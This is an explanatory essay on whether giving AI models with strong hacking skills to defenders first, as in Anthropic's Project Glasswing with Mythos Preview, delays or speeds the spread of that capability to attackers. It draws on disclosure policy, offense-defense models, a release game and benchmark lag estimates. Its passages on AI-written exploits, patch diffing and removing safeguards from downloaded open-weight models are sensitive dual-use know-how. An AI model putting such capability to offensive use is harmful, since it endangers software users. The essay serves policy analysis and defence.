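# Giving AI hacking capability to defenders first: does it slow or speed its spread to attackers?

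## What defender-first release is and what counts as spread

Defender-first release means giving an AI model with strong hacking skills to selected defenders before others can use it. The defenders are mostly organisations that write or run widely used software, and the developer expects them to use the model to find and fix flaws. In the best-known case, in April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations and withheld it from general sale. Other developers, including the Chinese company Z.ai, have since made restricted releases.

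Defender-first release gives defenders a head start, a period when they have a capability that attackers lack. The head start ends with proliferation, the spread of the capability to people whom its developer did not choose and cannot monitor. Whether a restricted release delays or hastens proliferation is hard to settle, and the answer depends partly on how people find and fix software flaws.

### From discovery to installation

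A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break in or do damage. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about.

The dates are well documented for one vulnerability, which was in wolfSSL, a free code library that other programs use to encrypt their connections. Billions of devices rely on it, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview found a flaw in how the library checks certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. The model also wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge a certificate and run a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors.

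According to Anthropic's public record of the case, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, its staff logged the flaw on 26 March 2026 and reported it to wolfSSL's maintainers, who acknowledged it the same day. Thirteen days later, on 8 April, the maintainers released a patch, a software change that removes a vulnerability. Anthropic made the details public on 2 June.

A patch protects only those who install it, and the record ends before that step because installation depends on many different people. wolfSSL is built into routers, industrial controllers and household gadgets. Each manufacturer has to include the corrected library in an update, and each owner has to install that update. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warned that some older or unsupported devices may never get the fix, and suggested cutting them off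 from the internet.

Installation can also go quickly. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The developers fixed it with three lines of code on 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic announced the model. Anyone who used the system's automatic patching tool had protection that day, according to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9*. Administrators who worked from the source code still had to rebuild and install the kernel, the core of the system, according to the patch notice from OpenBSD (2026).

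In both cases the finder followed coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainer first and the public later, by convention after about 90 days. The delay gives maintainers time to write a patch and users time to install it. Developers have refined this rule. For example, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a seven-day target when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

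Two assumptions behind the convention are now less reliable. The first was that two people would rarely find the same flaw independently, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. The second was that attackers would take a while to learn from a patch what vulnerability it removed. They can do this by comparing the software before and after the patch, a technique known as patch diffing, and AI has made it fast. In *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), written for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch is released. She calls the period between a fix coming out and a user installing it the "patch gap".

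Both organisations shortened their deadlines in November 2026. Project Zero dropped the 30 extra days it used to allow for installation, and will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are serious and 45 days otherwise. The patch gap complicates a defender-first release because every fix the chosen defenders publish also gives anyone who can read it a clue to the flaw it repairs.

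### Why the same skill serves repair and attack

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and finding it takes the same work for them as for attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration. A maintainer would use that report to write a patch, but it could also give a criminal the start of an attack.

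Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit for it, and points out that an attacker needs to do both. A model can be much better at the first than the second. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, was good at finding flaws, but when Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment, which left out some of the browser's usual defences. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes this jump as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports an improvement over earlier models.

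Carlini and colleagues give reason to doubt that a developer can keep a model's skill at finding flaws and leave out the skill of exploiting them. Mythos Preview gained the ability to write exploits without being trained for it, through general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone. The same improvements made it better at writing patches. Defenders also have a use for exploits. When the team examined a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, it seemed at first from the source code that a standard protection would block any attack. Only the attempt to write an exploit showed that the protection did not apply.

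Helpful and harmful requests are also hard to tell apart, so safeguards strict enough to stop attackers get in the way of defenders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this a dual-use dilemma. Defender-first release is one way around the problem, because the developer judges the person asking instead of the request.

This doesn't settle which side gains more. Carlini and colleagues point to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to software until something crashes. When fuzzers were first used at scale, some people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The team expects language models to follow the same course eventually, but concedes that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. The precedent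 is only suggestive, because Anthropic has an interest in the forecast and because fuzzers find crashes but don't write exploits.

### Closed models, open-weight models and the limits of recall

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets users reach the model only through its own service, so it can watch for misuse, block an account, tighten the safeguards for everyone at once, or switch the model off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and alter them.

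Nobody can take back downloaded weights, because each download is a complete copy that works without the developer. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users, but that anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a correction onto existing copies, and a user who holds the weights can train away the safeguards. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, it likewise noted that people who host the model themselves can get around such safeguards, however well the safeguards resist clever prompts.

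Publishing the weights of a capable model is therefore immediate and permanent proliferation. A closed model's capability can also spread less directly. Thieves might copy the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. More often, another developer reaches the same level of skill and publishes its own weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

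Some events that look like spread don't qualify. A criminal who tricks a closed model into helping has misused the capability, but the developer can still notice and cut off the account. An attacker who steals one exploit, or works one out from a patch, can break into some systems but can't use it to find the next flaw. Such events can do serious damage without making the capability spread any sooner, which is one reason to measure damage separately from when the capability spreads.

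### The developer's four options

A developer that has trained a model of this kind can release it to everyone, release it to defenders first, withhold it from everyone, or keep it in-house and report only what it finds.

General release reaches every defender, including small firms and volunteers that any selection committee would overlook, but also every attacker who can get past the safeguards. In May 2026 Anthropic stated that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of a model like Mythos Preview.

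Defender-first release takes different forms. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay the public release by about two weeks, with the most sensitive cyber functions limited at first to selected partners and verified users, as KrASIA reported. It then published the weights for anyone to download. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models. Z.ai gave defenders a very short head start with a known end, whereas a head start on a closed model lasts until someone else catches up or the model leaks, which nobody can date in advance.

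Withholding the model from everyone minimizes the number of people who could leak it, but it fixes no vulnerabilities and does not stop other developers from building the same thing.

As a middle course, the developer can run the model on other people's software and send the maintainers only the findings, so no outsider handles the model. Anthropic does this for open-source projects alongside its restricted release, and has since added OSS Scanner, a free service that scans critical projects at their maintainers' request. The drawback is the labour involved, since independent human review limits how many flaws Anthropic can report, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The developer also needs permission to examine closed-source software, whereas a company that has the model can scan its own code and fix the flaws without contacting anyone.

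On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview to defenders first, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. About 150 more followed from June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said it had no plans to make this model generally available. It gave three reasons: the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and defenders had to act before that happened. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Willison (2026),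 an independent programmer, remarked in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was justified.

### Date and harm

Anthropic argued for Glasswing on the assumption that attackers would eventually get the capability. The company promised that defenders would be better prepared when that happened, not that the release would delay it. A critic may therefore be right that the release will help attackers catch up without refuting Anthropic's argument.

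The question of whether a defender-first release slows or speeds the spread of hacking capability has to be split into whether it changes when attackers get the capability and whether it changes how much harm they can do with it at that point. A release could, for example, give attackers the capability sooner but reduce the harm they can do with it.

| | Attackers can do less harm on that date | Attackers can do more harm on that date |
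|---|---|---|
| **Attackers get the capability later** | The model stays with the chosen defenders, who fix the most important software, and users install the fixes. | The model stays with the chosen defenders, but everyone else goes without it and is unprepared when attackers catch up. |
| **Attackers get the capability earlier** | Someone leaks the model, or a rival hurries to copy it, but the most important fixes are already in place. | Someone leaks the model while most of the flaws it can find are still open. |

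Here is an example of the lower left cell, using invented numbers. Suppose that without the release, attackers would get the capability in month 12, when 1,000 serious vulnerabilities would still be unpatched on systems in use. With the release, they get it through a leak in month 10, but users have by then installed fixes for 600 of the 1,000. Attackers therefore get the capability two months earlier but have 400 vulnerabilities to exploit instead of 1,000. Because they also have two extra months to use it, a full comparison would add up the harm with and without the release over a fixed period, such as two years.

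The upper right cell is close to what some critics of Glasswing fear. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complained that defenders had been denied the most advanced model just as attackers gained open-weight models not far behind it. If he is right, the restriction harmed defenders without changing when attackers got the capability, because Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.2 gave attackers what they needed regardless of what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

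Both questions compare the release with an alternative, which has to be stated. For the date, the alternative is when attackers would have got the capability had the developer chosen differently. Almost any restricted release looks like a delay compared with a general release with weak safeguards. The same release can look like an acceleration compared with withholding the model from everyone, because more people have access and could leak it, and rivals have learned that such a model is possible. But attackers need only one route to the capability. If another developer is going to publish equivalent weights in month six, secrecy at the first developer cannot delay attackers past month six, and a leak in month eight does not bring the date forward.

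To judge the release's effect on harm, we compare it with the flaws that would have stayed open without it. A repair counts in favour of the release only if it would otherwise have come later or not at all. Defenders were already finding flaws before April 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without access to start with the models already on sale. Damage, likewise, counts against the release only if the release adds to it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that publishing a model's weights adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that a series of small increases, each easy to excuse, can add up to a large one, and this applies to restricted releases too.

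## Working out whether a head start protects anyone

Fixing a flaw reduces harm only if attackers would otherwise have used it. Long before AI models could find flaws, security researchers disagreed about how often that is the case, and their arguments are still the best place to start.

### What publishing a flaw costs and saves

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2005) compared two scenarios for the same flaw. In one, a well-meaning researcher finds it first. The vendor publishes a fix along with a description of the flaw, and attackers use the description to break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. In the other, a criminal finds the flaw first and uses it in secret with a few associates. Eventually someone notices, the vendor publishes a fix, and the same wave of public attacks follows. The researcher's discovery therefore prevents the damage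 from the secret attacks.

But a flaw may also lie unnoticed for good, in which case publishing it causes attacks that would never have happened. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Reporting it brings on the public attacks for certain. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless someone rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability p. Rescorla assumed that this person would always be a criminal, which tilts the sum towards reporting. Even so, reporting lowers the expected cost only if:

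p × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

If the public attacks would do 100 units of damage and the secret ones 25, staying silent leads to expected damage of 125p, compared with 100 for reporting, so reporting is better only when p is above 0.8. If users install the fix slowly, that threshold rises, because attackers have more unprotected machines to hit after the announcement.

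To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that finders were using up the supply of flaws. The fewer flaws a program has, the more sharply discoveries should fall off as it ages, and the more often two people searching it should find the same one. He analysed well over a thousand vulnerabilities from a US government database. In the four operating systems he examined separately, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, he found no reliable decline. When he pooled the data, a method he expected to exaggerate any decline, he got a half-life of about two and a half years, meaning that half of the flaws would be found in that time.

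Even that estimate gave little support for reporting, because people would rather bear a cost later than now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting pays only if discovery by a criminal costs at least 12% more than discovery by a researcher, and Rescorla doubted that it did. He admitted that his data were poor and that he had not proved the search for flaws useless. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) did find that the pool of flaws in OpenBSD was being depleted, although his later work with Stuart Schechter, which used more data, showed that depletion began later and was slower than he had first estimated.

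AI changes the numbers in this inequality more than its logic. When many people can run similar models on the same code, p goes up, and Anthropic has already reported more frequent rediscovery. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) reached a compatible result by modeling a game between vendors, users and a hacker. In that game, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for zero-days with little effort, which AI makes possible. AI also speeds up patch diffing, which worsens the public attacks on the other side of the inequality.

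Rescorla also noted that the case for fixing a flaw is stronger if the vendor can do so without revealing it. He was thinking of routine updates to closed-source software, though he wasn't sure they would keep the flaw hidden from attackers who reverse engineered them. The point applies more clearly to a company that fixes code on its own servers, since it ships nothing for attackers to study. The fix then creates almost no risk for the public, so even a small chance that someone else will find the flaw justifies fixing it.

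If a flaw is worth reporting, someone still has to decide how long to keep it secret. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how the length of that delay affects the speed and quality of the vendor's patch. Immediate disclosure gives attackers the description before users have a fix. But if the flaw can stay secret indefinitely, a vendor that bears only part of its users' losses has little reason to hurry, and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime. The best deadline therefore gives the vendor time to write a patch without letting it put off the work.

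Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Oracle's Gambit* that any such deadline depends on assumptions about rediscovery and patch diffing, and that AI has weakened those assumptions. They therefore look at an earlier decision, in which the developer delays attackers' access to the tool that finds flaws instead of delaying news of a single flaw.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

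Giving everyone a better tool might seem neutral. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that it need not be. In their simplest model, software contains N vulnerabilities, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds D. The two search at random, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

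A × (N − D) / N

Here is how that works out for a program with 1,000 vulnerabilities. The numbers are invented.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 500 | 50 |
| 500 | 900 | 50 |

The first four rows give both sides the same ability. As that ability grows, the attacker does better at first, because two random searches through a large supply of flaws mostly find different ones. The attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. After that, the number that only the attacker finds shrinks, because the defender finds so many. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They consider it consistent with Rescorla's pessimism at low levels of effort, but they expect defenders to gain in the end if the tools become good enough.

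The last two rows show what a head start could do. If a new model raises both sides from 100 discoveries to 500, the attacker's stock rises from 90 zero-days to 250. If only the defender gets the model, the stock falls to 50. If the defender has reached 900 by the time the attacker reaches 500, the stock is still 50, because the defender got through the dangerous middle of the range while the attacker was still weak.

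Whether a head start protects defenders depends on their being able to find nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws. They say that if new flaws are introduced, defenders gain the long-run advantage only if they find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Developers can slow the appearance of new flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions proposals to have AI rewrite large bodies of code for greater security. Defenders also benefit if two automated tools tend to find the same flaws, because the attacker's tool will then find fewer that the defender has missed.

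The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, which is probably its most misleading feature. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes a firm where new flaws keep joining a repair queue handled by a limited staff. When the queue gets too long, the staff also get worse at picking out the urgent cases. Finding flaws faster is not enough to make such a firm safe. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), even a firm that patches quickly can fall behind if it finds its flaws too late, because the number of attackers interested in a flaw can grow for as long as it stays open.

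Nobody knows N for any large program, so nobody can say where defenders are on this curve. A useful model of a head start must also include time, since finding flaws, repairing them and installing the fixes each take a while.

### The release decision as a race

Landolt and colleagues model the release as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The game lasts 48 one-week rounds, and the developer moves first by choosing a window W. The defender gets the new model immediately, while the attacker has only the previous one until W weeks have passed. A window of zero is a general release. The developer can also withhold the new model from both sides for all 48 weeks.

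The defender and the attacker then race over the same vulnerability. The defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker has to find it and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the defender ships the patch, the attacker can also work backwards from it instead of searching for the vulnerability. Each side attempts one step a week and, if it fails, tries again the next week. Each attempt has a fixed probability of success that depends on the model in use, except that shipping always succeeds.

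A strike does one unit of damage if no system has the patch, and proportionally less as users install it. The share of systems with the patch starts at zero when the defender releases it and grows by 11 percentage points a week, so every system is patched after about nine weeks.

Landolt and colleagues solve the game by working backward from the last week, finding each side's best move in each week. They repeat this for every possible window and choose the one that gives the developer the highest payoff, which is the defender's result minus a penalty for each week of delay.

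These are the weekly chances of success they used for the two most recent models:

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the vulnerability (both sides) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Work backwards from a patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The average wait for a step is 1 divided by its weekly chance of success, so a step with a chance of 0.25 takes four weeks on average. Adding up the waits gives each side's average total time. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks to have a working exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks to ship a patch, where the final 1 is the week spent shipping it. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks to have a working exploit.

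| Who has which model | Attacker ready | Defender ships | Ahead on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

When both sides have the same model, the attacker finishes first because it has fewer steps to complete. Upgrading from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3.0, mainly because it nearly doubles the chance of writing an exploit. A general release would therefore double the attacker's lead. If only the defender gets Mythos Preview, the attacker still takes 11.7 weeks but the defender takes 10.2, so the defender finishes first.

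These are averages, and individual races vary widely. With the weekly chances in the table, the attacker's finishing time with Opus 4.6 has a standard deviation of nearly eight weeks, which is much larger than a lead of a week and a half. The head start improves the defender's odds across a large number of vulnerabilities, but the attacker will still win many individual races.

### Why users stay exposed after the defender wins

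Suppose everything takes its average time. The defender ships the patch in week 10.2, and the attacker is ready in week 11.7. By then only about 17% of systems have the patch, so the attacker can still hit the other 83%. That share shrinks steadily until week 19, when the last user installs it.

One way to measure exposure is to count a week in which every system is open to attack as one full week, and a week in which half are open as half a week. With the head start, exposure in this example is about 3.1 full weeks. With a general release, the attacker is ready three weeks before the patch ships, and exposure is about 7.6 full weeks. The head start removes more than half of the exposure, but some remains even though the patch ships before the attacker is ready.

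A longer lead would give limited extra protection, because attackers can use the patch itself to build an exploit. An attacker who can't find the flaw unaided but can turn a patch into an exploit within a week gets about 3.6 full weeks of exposure, however long the head start lasts. If users installed patches twice as fast, that figure would fall to 1.4. In the full game, which has two vulnerabilities, exploits built from patches account for up to 54% of attacks when installation is slow, and for none once coverage grows by about 0.45 a week.

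### What the game recommends

Landolt and colleagues first gave the attacker and defender the same model, then upgraded both from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview. Attack frequency, apparently the share of weeks in which the attacker strikes, rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's overall result hardly changed. The researchers compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to keep running to stay in the same place.

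They then looked for the best way to release Mythos Preview when attackers had Opus 4.6. With two vulnerabilities, the best head start for the defender was 24 weeks. Compared with a general release, it reduced attack frequency by roughly a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, which is about the same as when both sides had GPT-4o. Withholding the model from everyone did worse than the head start because it gave the defender no advantage.

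With one vulnerability, the median best window was 12 weeks, probably because an attacker who got Mythos Preview in week 12 and started from scratch would, on average, be ready in about week 19, just as the last users were installing the patch. Adding a second vulnerability roughly doubles the time the defender needs, because the defender can attempt only one step a week, and the best window doubles too.

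Landolt and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the exact rates by redrawing them at random 150 times for each of four successive model releases, with a single vulnerability. Giving defenders some early access beat the alternatives in 80% to 95% of draws.

| New model, and the one attackers still have | Draws favouring early release | Median best window | Average fall in attack frequency |
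|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, after GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Opus 4.5, after o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.6, after Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview, after Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

The smallest benefit came from Opus 4.6, which was only slightly better than its predecessor. This fits the paper's main argument that the gap in skill between the two sides, rather than the level they share, protects the defender.

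### How far to trust the numbers

The weekly chances are the weakest part of the calibration because they are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the chances from benchmark results. The random draws reflect how much the five simulated experts disagreed, so they cannot reveal a mistake that all five shared. A figure of 95% therefore describes how stable the answer is within the panel's range of estimates, not the probability that early release is right.

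The panel's estimates may be too slow. Under its rates, a defender who has found a flaw with Mythos Preview needs almost seven more weeks to ship a patch, whereas wolfSSL's maintainers shipped theirs 13 days after Anthropic's report. If both sides completed every step before installation in a seventh of the time, the head start would spare users about 0.7 full weeks of exposure instead of 4.5, because the defender's lead would be only hours or days while installation still took nine weeks.

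The installation rate is questionable too. Landolt and colleagues based it on a report by the security company Edgescan, which gives an average time to fix of about 63 days, or nine weeks. But their formula uses nine weeks as the time for everyone to install the patch, which makes the average four and a half. If the average really is nine weeks, coverage grows at about 0.056 a week and takes 18 weeks to complete. In the worked example, the exposure that remains despite the head start then rises from 3.1 full weeks to 7.5. The head start still prevents about as much exposure as before, but more than twice as much remains. The formula also leaves out devices that never get the patch.

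The game also includes at most three vulnerabilities, because the number of situations it must calculate grows exponentially as more are added. A real defender may have hundreds of reports waiting, many of them about flaws that no attacker is looking for. The pattern of 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 for two is not a reliable guide to a backlog of that size, since large organisations repair many flaws in parallel. The queueing models represent large backlogs better but are less useful for deciding when to release.

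Landolt and colleagues also chose the penalty for delay. They set it at 0.05 units a week, a twentieth of the damage an attacker does in a week when nobody has the patch. Over the 24-week window the penalty adds up to 1.2 units, while the window improves the defender's result by 3.48 units before the penalty is subtracted. If the penalty were more than about 0.145 units a week, the same window would be worse than a general release, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile. The losses from delay are hard to estimate. They include the developer's lost sales and the value of the model to everyone waiting for it, and a developer may care more about the sales. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, likewise finds that withholding, staged access and immediate release can each be best, and that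 a high value of wider availability can justify a shorter window.

According to the same working paper, attackers who expect defenders to repair a flaw soon have a reason to hurry, a response that fixed weekly rates rule out. Criminals might put more people or computing power into the search during the window, or use exploits they had been saving. The extra attacks provoked by the head start would then offset some of its benefit.

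The game's other simplifications skew its results in different directions. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can, so the defender looks stronger. The attacker cares only about damage and not expense, which makes attacks look more frequent. The game also has only one defender, so it leaves out firms that aren't given early access. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) suggests what could happen to those firms if attackers get the capability before they do. In one example, AI quadruples both the rate at which vulnerabilities appear and the rate of attack while the defence stays the same, and the number of open vulnerabilities grows substantially.

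Early evidence from Glasswing agrees with the direction of the result, if not its size. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that could not get it. The firms with access published many more vulnerabilities without taking longer to fix them, and attackers were already exploiting a smaller share of those vulnerabilities at publication. We would expect this if defenders were getting to flaws first. But Mosk could see only when vendors released fixes, not when users installed them, and in the worked example the delay before installation leaves people exposed.

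### The shortest of three periods

The most serious omission is that the game leaves out ways the head start could end early. The attacker gets the new model exactly when the developer allows it. Nobody can steal the model, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work. In reality, the developer controls its own release date but can't rule out theft or decide when competitors release similar models.

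Attackers get the capability when the developer opens access, when a rival releases a model of similar skill that they can use, or when the original model leaks, whichever comes first. Let R be the time until the rival's release and L the time until a leak, both counted, like W, from the day defenders start using the model. Then:

real head start = the shortest of W, R and L

Suppose a developer plans a window of 24 weeks, a rival publishes equivalent weights after 16 weeks, and no leak occurs until week 40. The head start lasts 16 weeks. The last eight weeks of the window protect nobody, but they still add a delay penalty of 0.4 units at the rate Landolt and colleagues used, and they keep the model from defenders who could have been using it.

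Putting average dates into this rule can overstate the head start. Suppose the rival is equally likely to publish in week 12 or week 36, an average of week 24. A 24-week window then gives a head start of either 12 or 24 weeks, which averages 18. The average is below 24 because a rival that publishes early shortens the head start, but one that publishes late can't extend it beyond W. The risk of a leak also lowers the average. If the model has a 2% chance of leaking each week, it has a 62% chance of lasting 24 weeks without a leak, and the average head start is about 19 weeks even with no rivals.

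R may also be shorter than it looks, because a rival's model doesn't have to match Mythos Preview to undo the defender's advantage. If a model were only a quarter of the way from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in its chances of finding a flaw and writing an exploit, an attacker using it would need 4.1 + 5.9 = 10.0 weeks, slightly less than the defender's 10.2. The defender would still be better off than under a general release, but would no longer finish first on average. Estimates of R should therefore consider when the first model good enough to let attackers finish first will arrive, as well as the first to match Mythos Preview.

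A closed model with effective safeguards does not end the head start, however capable it is, because attackers can't use it freely. If one country's intelligence service steals such a model, defenders lose their head start against that service, and the developer might not learn of the theft for months. Ordinary criminals may still have to wait for an open-weight model. The same release could therefore give a hospital worried about ransomware gangs a much longer head start than a ministry worried about foreign spies.

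The UK institute measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models, which would put R at roughly 17 to 30 weeks. The 24-week window falls within that range. If R is 17 weeks, a patch that the defender shipped on the average date would have reached about 75% of systems when the head start ended, or about 38% if installation is as slow as the corrected rate suggests.

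## Estimating when attackers will have the same capability

### Matching dates at equal scores

The UK institute estimated that open-weight models reach a given level of skill four to seven months after closed models do. To measure this capability lag, testers give the same tasks to an open-weight model and a series of closed models, find the closed model with the same score, and count the months between the two releases.

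AISI used two kinds of test for its July 2026 figures. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suited a beginner with a technical background, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, did about as well as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

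The other test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. This range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro therefore lagged the best closed models by more than seven months on the range, and the headline figure doesn't include this result.

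AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months, so it seems to have shortened since then.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. In the table below, a token is a chunk of text that a model reads or writes.

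| What AISI paid for | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A range attempt of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| A short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The US government's testers reached a similar result in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several cyber benchmarks into one scale and placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. One of those benchmarks, ExploitBench, covers 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch, and is scored on how powerful an exploit it builds. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. It was therefore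 well behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on this test, although Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as a rival to both in working as an agent.

Two later measurements cover newer models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) used a cyber version of Epoch's aggregate capability index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covered an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in October, with its weights following in November. On three new ranges with stronger security, the model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

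| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step range | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4-Pro | 32-step range | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
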